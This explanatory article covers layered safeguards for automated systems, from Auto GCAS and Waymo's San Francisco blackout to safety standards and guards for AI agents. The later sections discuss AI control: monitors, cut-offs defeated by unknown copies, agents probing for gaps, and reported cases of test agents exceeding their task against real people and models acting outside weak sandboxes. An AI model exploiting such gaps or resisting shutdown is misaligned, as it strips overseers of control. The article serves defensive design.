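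Some of the saves are strong evidence that the system prevented a crash. In one, a student pilot fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and his F-16 headed for the ground. The system began to pull up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a meeting between the test team and a trainee who had survived the same kind of blackout. Other saves may be harder to judge, since a pilot who was awake might have pulled up in time.

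AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. If that is right, and such crashes still cause 75% of deaths, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. A count of saves cannot confirm this, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out needless interventions.

AFRL describes Auto GCAS as a software update. It therefore adds little or no hardware and works through the aircraft's own controls, so an electrical failure could disable it along with everything else. It has still saved lives because the part that failed was the pilot, and Auto GCAS can work independently of the pilot, using a flight computer and terrain map that are not damaged when the pilot faints.

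A learned AI pilot would probably share more with Auto GCAS than a human pilot does, including navigation data and perhaps a computer. If it trained with Auto GCAS running, it might also come to depend on it, as some simulated controllers did with their safety layers. Human pilots may also come to depend on it somewhat, but they have strong reasons not to rely on a last-moment rescue.

### Waymo's backup equipment

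Waymo (2017) lists backups for its cars' steering, braking, power and computing, and reports that the cars run thousands of checks a second to find faults. *Waymo's Backup Systems*, from Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public education campaign that Waymo launched, adds that a second computer runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main system has failed.

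The other backups make that stop possible. If one braking or steering system fails, the car needs the other to slow down and keep to its path. Backup power has to keep the essential equipment running until the car stops. Waymo orders its vehicles with duplicate braking and steering actuators, the devices that move these systems, and specifies how they must perform after a fault. It tests them on closed courses and in the field.

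This arrangement is fail-operational for a short time and fail-safe after that. The car keeps driving only until it can stop. Because the second computer does not have to finish the trip, its job is simpler than the main computer's, as with the pacemaker's Safety Mode.

These are Waymo's statements about its design, and they do not show how often the backups have worked. They mostly concern equipment failures. A second computer that takes over when the main one crashes may do nothing when the main one is working normally but makes a bad decision. Waymo relies on other safeguards against bad decisions, including its validation layer and, in some situations, people who answer queries the cars send.

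### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Around 21,000 were still without power the next morning.

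Waymo's cars had their own power and were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they could also request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

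On the street, this looked like a breakdown. Videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others.

City officials asked residents to stay off the roads so that emergency services could get through. Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

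The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. After the blackout, it gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate with the city and update its training for first responders. By 5 January 2026, Smart Cities Dive had reported that the software change was on its way to the whole fleet.

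The table separates Waymo's descriptions of its safeguards from the evidence of that day.

| Safeguard | What Waymo says it does | What the blackout showed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup computer | Stops the car safely if the main system fails | Probably nothing, since Waymo reports no computer failures |
| Backup brakes, steering and power | Cover for faults in the main equipment | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
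| Rule for dark traffic lights | Treats the junction as a four-way stop | Cars made more than 7,000 crossings, but some waited for help first |
| Confirmation checks | Help the car make the safest choice | Requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them |
| Pausing the service | Keeps the fleet from adding to congestion | Waymo could still direct its cars to park, but only after they had added to the congestion |

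### How a shared helper becomes a bottleneck

The confirmation checks were a safety measure for each car, but all the cars depended on the same support team. A small team can normally serve a large fleet because the cars' requests are mostly unrelated, but a blackout makes all the cars send the same request at once. The result was a common-cause failure, although nothing in the cars had broken.

Waymo has not said how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars, and each drives for two hours between questions. That produces about five questions a minute. Ten people who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 20 a minute, so the cars hardly wait.

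Now suppose that dark traffic lights make each car ask a question after every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet would produce 30 questions a minute if nobody had to wait, but the team can still answer only 20. Cars that are waiting do not ask new questions, so the backlog stops growing at some point. The average wait, including the answer itself, is then about

number of cars / answers per minute − minutes of driving between questions

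or 600/20 − 20 = 10 minutes. At any moment, about 200 cars, a third of the fleet, are standing still.

Doubling the team or halving the number of questions would remove most of the delay. Waymo changed its software to reduce the number of questions, which is cheaper and does not require finding extra staff during an emergency.

The change also means that the cars make more decisions without a human check. Waymo evidently believes that most of the cars' requests to staff were unnecessary, and it may be right, given how many dark signals the cars crossed. Stopping for an unnecessary request is much like a spurious trip. But some requests may have prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not published how often staff told a car to wait or do something different. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduces safety.

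The checks were also a limited safeguard from the start. Unlike the Therac-20's circuits and Auto GCAS, which operated without a request, they were triggered only when the car's own software registered a need for confirmation. An error the software made with high confidence would not have triggered a check.

### When a whole fleet stops

A single robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane is usually a minor problem, because other drivers can go around it and Waymo can send someone to move it. If many stop together, they block one another and the staff who could move them, and possibly fire engines and ambulances. Stopping was therefore not a safe state for the fleet that day, even if it was reasonable for each car.

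Waymo's own response supports this. It had the stopped cars pull over and park instead of leaving them where they were. A parked car is much safer than one waiting at a junction because it is no longer blocking the road.

The harm is harder to judge. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the outage and the dark traffic lights, and says its own delays added to it "in some cases". That is probably fair, since human drivers were struggling too, but Waymo has an interest in that explanation. Its account leaves out how many cars stopped, where and for how long, and whether any of them delayed an emergency vehicle, all of which a proper assessment would need.

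The problem was at the level of the fleet, so better backups inside each car would not have helped. A fleet-level safeguard would have to watch for different signs, such as a growing backlog or dozens of cars stopped in the same district. It could then stop sending cars into the area and tell those already there to park before the streets filled up.

Stanford CIS adds that clearing a jam may require moving particular cars before others, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Parking has limits too, because a few hundred cars need a few hundred free spaces at the kerb, in a part of the city where traffic may already have stopped.

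## Standards, law and expert argument: safeguards for AI that acts through software

Waymo largely decided for itself which backups its cars would carry. Companies that build chemical plants or hospital equipment have less freedom, because regulators and customers expect them to follow technical standards. Those standards include strict rules about keeping a safeguard separate from the machine it guards. The rules were written for physical machinery, but an AI agent can do harm without controlling any, so only some of them apply to it.

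### Keeping control and protection apart

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, and the commission's IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Both distinguish the control system, which runs the process, from the safety system, which steps in when the process becomes dangerous. Designers must either keep the two separate and independent or build the control system to the same strict rules as the safety system. The second option is expensive for ordinary software and may be impossible for a neural network. This rule should prevent machines like the Therac-25, whose software both ran the beam and checked it.

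Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the parts of a system that deal with hazards need the strongest evidence, which is practical to obtain only for something small and simple. Engineers therefore separate those parts from the rest of the system and protect them from it, a practice called partitioning. Bloomfield and Rushby add that each new protection brings its own hazard. For example, a fire suppression system reduces the danger of fire, but engineers have to consider what happens if it fails.

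Under IEC 61508, designers must also assume that a control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record is, unless they build it as a safety system. If the target for a plant is at most one accident in 10 million hours, the separate safety system then has to miss fewer than one danger in 100.

This rule would avoid most of the testing problem for a learned controller. But Terrosi and colleagues' objection still applies, because retraining the controller can change the dangers the safety system has to handle.

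IEC 61511 has stricter rules on power for safety equipment that needs it to do its job, such as an electric pump that supplies water to fight fires, than for systems that shut the process down, as most safety systems in process plants do. It requires designers to back up the supply to such equipment, for example with a battery, and to make sure that the system detects a loss of power. A car at motorway speed and an artificial heart would both fall under the stricter rules.

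### Safe after one fault

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to be "single fault safe", meaning it poses no unacceptable risk when any one protection has failed or any one abnormal condition is present.

The rule is stricter than it sounds, because it counts a fault and any other fault it causes as one. A designer therefore can't treat a short circuit and the alarm failure it causes as separate faults. If nobody would notice the first fault, the designer also has to consider what happens when a second one occurs. SynCardia's Freedom driver is hard to reconcile with this rule, because a single failed circuit board could stop both the pump and its alarm.

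The rule works well for parts that break one at a time. It is harder to apply to a trained network, which can give a dangerous answer even when every part works. One could treat the network's error as the single fault and ask whether the rest of the device would still keep the patient safe. This useful test leads to the same conclusion as IEC 61508, that something other than the network has to catch the mistake.

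### What the standards do with AI

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards has made the text public in an identical Indian standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it.

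TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into four main levels according to how close the AI is to the safety system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system during operation | A network that detects people and stops a robot |
| B | A tool for developing the safety system | A program that helps engineers write its code |
| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | A program that makes the safety system act more or less often |
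| D | Outside the safety system and unable to affect it | A program confined to a sandbox |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing standards and Class II with some additional methods. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. At levels A to C, TR 5469 offers no acceptable way to use Class III technology. At level D, technology of any class is acceptable, including a model that keeps learning while in use.

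This strongly supports outside layers. If engineers can't show that a model is safe, they should put it where it can't interfere with whatever provides the safety. But a sandbox or a separate processor may not be enough to reach level D, because a learned controller that often steers a machine towards danger makes the safety system act more often, which is the document's example of level C. To reach level D, designers need to control the model's behaviour as well as its access.

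TR 5469 describes three arrangements for the rest of the system, any of which may be enough:

- a backup without AI, which can be as simple as switching off the power
- a supervisor that keeps the model's actions within limits
- several models that vote

The first two are close to the Simplex systems and filters that researchers have tested in aircraft. The document sensibly warns that if the supervisor's limits are too simple and tight, the model behaves just like the limiter, and there is no point in using a model.

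The voting arrangement has the weakest support. The document suggests using different teams, training data and hardware for each model, but language models from different developers still share many mistakes. It also suggests simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures, but simulation can only find them in situations that somebody thought to simulate.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still unfinished in May 2026. It will be a technical specification, which can set requirements, whereas TR 5469 is a technical report, which only offers information. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, the requirements will cover both conventional safety functions around AI systems and AI inside safety functions. Designers will use them alongside the existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was at the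 committee draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

Both documents use IEC 61508's definition of harm, which is injury to people or damage to their health, property or the environment. An agent that leaks private messages or deceives a customer may cause none of these. Engineers could still use the methods, but they would first have to decide what counts as harm.

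### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is law, and it covers a wider range of harm, including harm to people's rights. Its robustness rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

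That sentence uses "may" twice, so a backup is one option and not a duty. The article doesn't require a separate safety layer, let alone one with its own power supply. It requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. It has no matching rule for a system that exploits gaps in its own safeguards, although the general duty of resilience might cover some such cases. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they note had received little attention.

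Under Article 14 of the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This requirement is reasonable for most software, but it assumes that a safe state exists.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Machinery will have its own version of the rules, also due by 2 August 2028.

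A type of system on the market before those dates is generally exempt from the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. Developers who retrain a model every few months may therefore have to argue about which version counts as a new design.

The same regulation redefined a "safety component" as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A learned checker fits this definition, so the high-risk rules could apply to the safeguard itself. That seems right, because a checker that fails without anyone noticing can be more dangerous than knowingly operating without one.

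Rules for agents are at an earlier stage. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. The institute is working with industry on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not want to impose requirements.

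### When the harm travels through networks and people

An incident at the AI Security Institute shows that an agent can cause harm without controlling a machine. In 2026, the institute tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access to take sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that staff paused the riskiest tests and were able to resume most of the work by 1 October.

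They made three changes first: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a review of how they design the tests and their environments. The third comes closest to IEC 61508's first priority, designing out the hazard before adding guards. The institute's account does not mention a power failure or a need for backup power. The agents had an ability they did not need in that form, and nobody was watching closely enough while they used it.

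Four kinds of outside layer are available for an agent like this.

| Outside layer | What it limits | What it leaves open | If the layer loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions held by another system | Which files, accounts and computers the agent can use | Harmful use of a permission the agent does have | The agent can't act, provided that every action needs approval |
| Rate limit | How much the agent can do before someone notices | A single very harmful action | Requests either stop or pass freely, depending on the design |
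| Separate log | Nothing directly, but people can find out what happened | Anything that happens before someone reads it | The agent acts unrecorded, unless each action has to wait for a log entry |
| Power cut-off | All computing on the machines it controls | Copies on other machines and actions already taken | The machines either stop or become impossible to stop this way |

Permissions work best when the agent never holds the password or key. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints. The agent sends refund requests to a separate payment program, which holds the bank credentials and only processes refunds of up to £50. The agent can't issue a £5,000 refund, whatever it writes, as long as the payment program has no exploitable bug and the agent can't edit the program's settings.

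A *rate limit* caps the total. If the payment program allows 20 refunds an hour and staff always notice a problem within three hours, the most the shop can lose is

20 refunds per hour × £50 × 3 hours = £3,000

Like the braking rule for a car, this limit holds whatever the agent is trying to do. But it has to apply to the shop's agents together, because if the shop runs 100 copies and gives each its own limit, the possible loss rises to £300,000. The calculation is also useless when a single action does the harm, such as posting a customer's medical history online.

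A *separate log* is a record that the agent can't change or delete. People need it to work out what went wrong and to notice problems in time for the other layers to be useful, though it prevents nothing by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby say logging may deserve the same protection as other critical functions. Their example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose failures were very hard to prove.

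### The limits of a power cut-off

Cutting the power is the most physical of these layers and the most like the Therac-20's circuits. A program can't run on a computer without electricity, so the cut-off works even if nobody understands the program or the program doesn't respond to commands to stop. TR 5469 accepts it as a backup where stopping is safe.

Cutting the power is less simple in a data centre. Operators install batteries and generators to keep the computers running when the grid fails, much as the CardioWest console carried reserve air, so disconnecting the building from the grid would only start the backups. A working cut-off has to act between the backup supply and the computers, and it may also shut down other customers' programs on the same equipment. If one of those customers is a hospital, a spurious trip could be serious.

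Copies are a bigger problem. A language model is a set of files, and its developer may run it in many places at once. Suppose a company runs an agent in ten data centres, each with a cut-off that works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten stop is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Shutting down an AI that runs as several copies requires every cut-off to work, whereas an artificial heart needs only one working source of pumping. If ten copies have switches and an eleventh is running on a computer that nobody knows about, the switches cannot stop them all, however reliable they are.

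Cutting the power can't undo what the agent has already done. Emails it sent remain in other people's inboxes, a bank may already have made a transfer, and any program it installed on another computer keeps running. The model's files also survive, so someone can start it again. A cut-off is therefore most useful early, so it needs a monitor that detects trouble quickly and someone with the authority to act on it.

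### What independent power adds for an agent

A separate power supply protects a safety layer only against power loss, and how much that matters depends on where the layer runs. If an agent and its monitor share a supply, a power cut usually stops both, so the agent can't send commands. The danger arises when the monitor is in another building and loses power while the agent keeps running.

A second power supply for the monitor would help, but it is cheaper to have the monitor issue permissions that expire after a minute unless it renews them. If the monitor loses power, the agent can then continue for at most a minute. The same limit applies if the monitor's software crashes or its network connection breaks, which a second power supply would not prevent.

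Stopping software partway through a task can cause harm. An agent stopped while moving a hospital's records could leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. The safety layer should be able to finish or reverse the move, and it needs power for long enough to do so. Designers can often avoid the problem by having the agent work on a copy that becomes the official version only when the work is complete.

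Backup power does not correct a bad specification. If the shop had set its refund limit at £5,000 by mistake, a payment program with two batteries and a generator would still enforce that limit. The same is true of the institute's tests, where the agents had internet access because the staff had given it to them.

### The argument for simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby make the fullest case for conventional engineering around AI. Their starting principle is that people should trust a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely. They consider such understanding infeasible for learned systems, so they argue that designers should trust the model as little as possible and surround it with "guards", their word for safety layers.

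The first guard might itself use machine learning, with a simpler guard around it, and so on until the outermost guards are conventional programs that engineers can fully check. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "dependability" approach with a "trustworthiness" approach, in which developers try to gather evidence about the model itself through training, testing and analysis. They see the two as ends of a spectrum and accept that most real systems will need some of both.

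Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024, originally planned a more ambitious version of the same idea, a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only with a mathematical argument that the action was safe. The argument would have to show that the action met a written safety specification, given a model of how the relevant part of the world works. Finding such an argument can be extremely hard, but an AI could do it. Checking the argument is much easier, and a small conventional program can do it without relying on the AI that wrote it.

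This is an attractive division of labour, much like the one in Sha's sorting example. Its weak point is the model of the world, because a valid proof about an inaccurate model guarantees very little.

### Shared failures

Critics of relying on such layers first object that a single cause could make several of them fail. Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques with seven ways they could fail and tentatively found considerable overlap in how the techniques fail.

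A defender of conventional guards can reply that this is a reason to use them. Dung and Mai mostly studied methods that shape the model itself, and a payment limit still works if training goes badly. The reply is convincing for limits of that kind, but weaker for a guard that is another language model, which may share the first model's mistakes. Even very different layers can fail together if one team writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions and reads its logs, because a danger the team hasn't thought of will get past all three.

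### Dangers that nobody can define

The second objection is that a guard needs a definition of danger. In a chemical plant, this might be pressure above a set limit, but there is no such limit for a misleading email or a subtly biased report. Bloomfield and Rushby propose drawing rules for these cases from general principles, ethics, written constitutions or reputation. But applying a rule against misleading people requires understanding what an email means and what its reader already believes, which in practice calls for another learned model.

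They also acknowledge that hazard analysis is inexact, even in conventional engineering, and that stating the assumptions about a system's surroundings is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job. For an agent on the internet, those surroundings include billions of people and computers.

Their side's best answer is that a guard can remove an ability without defining every misuse of it. An agent that can't send email can't mislead anyone by email. An agent that can write freely only to colleagues, and needs a person's approval to send anything outside the company, can do less damage than one with no limits on whom it writes to. Restricting abilities this way works, and cautious companies do the same with new employees. The drawback is that it makes the agent less useful, because the abilities that are hardest to guard are also the ones that make it useful. It also brings people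 back in as approvers, who can become a bottleneck, as Waymo's staff did during the blackout, or start approving everything.

### Failures that look for the gap

The third objection concerns strategic failure. Critics argue that safety engineering mostly has tools for faults that occur without regard to the safeguards, whereas advanced AI poses the same kind of problem as deliberate tampering. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, illustrates the difference. If a few bits change at random during transmission, the file almost certainly no longer matches its checksum. But someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum, so protecting against tampering requires a digital signature, which depends on a secret key.

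Supporters can answer that security is also conventional engineering. Locks, passwords and signatures are all designed with an opponent in mind, and security engineers ask what an attacker could do in the worst case. Withholding a permission hinders a clever agent as well as a clumsy one. This answer is largely right, and it means that the designer of a good outside layer has to protect the settings, the log and the keys from the agent, as well as check the agent's actions.

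The critics' best reply is that such barriers are only as good as their construction, and that the agents they contain are becoming more capable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which recent models acted outside weak sandboxes. This is little evidence about strong sandboxes, but it does show that a safety layer can't rely on the agent being unable to look for gaps, and that a test of the layer against last year's model may be out of date.

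The institute's position falls between the two sides. It argues that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. The usual approach it describes combines ordinary security and network monitoring with a second frontier model that reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. The security and network monitoring can enforce exact limits without understanding the agent, while the second model can judge things like whether an email is misleading. If the two flag the agent's actions for different reasons, the combination is stronger than either part. But the second model is a learned system with unknown gaps, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning it needs a simpler guard too. For an agent that handles refunds, that guard could be a spending cap. Nobody has yet built a comparably simple guard for an agent that writes persuasive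 messages to strangers, so the safest available choice is to restrict whom it can contact.
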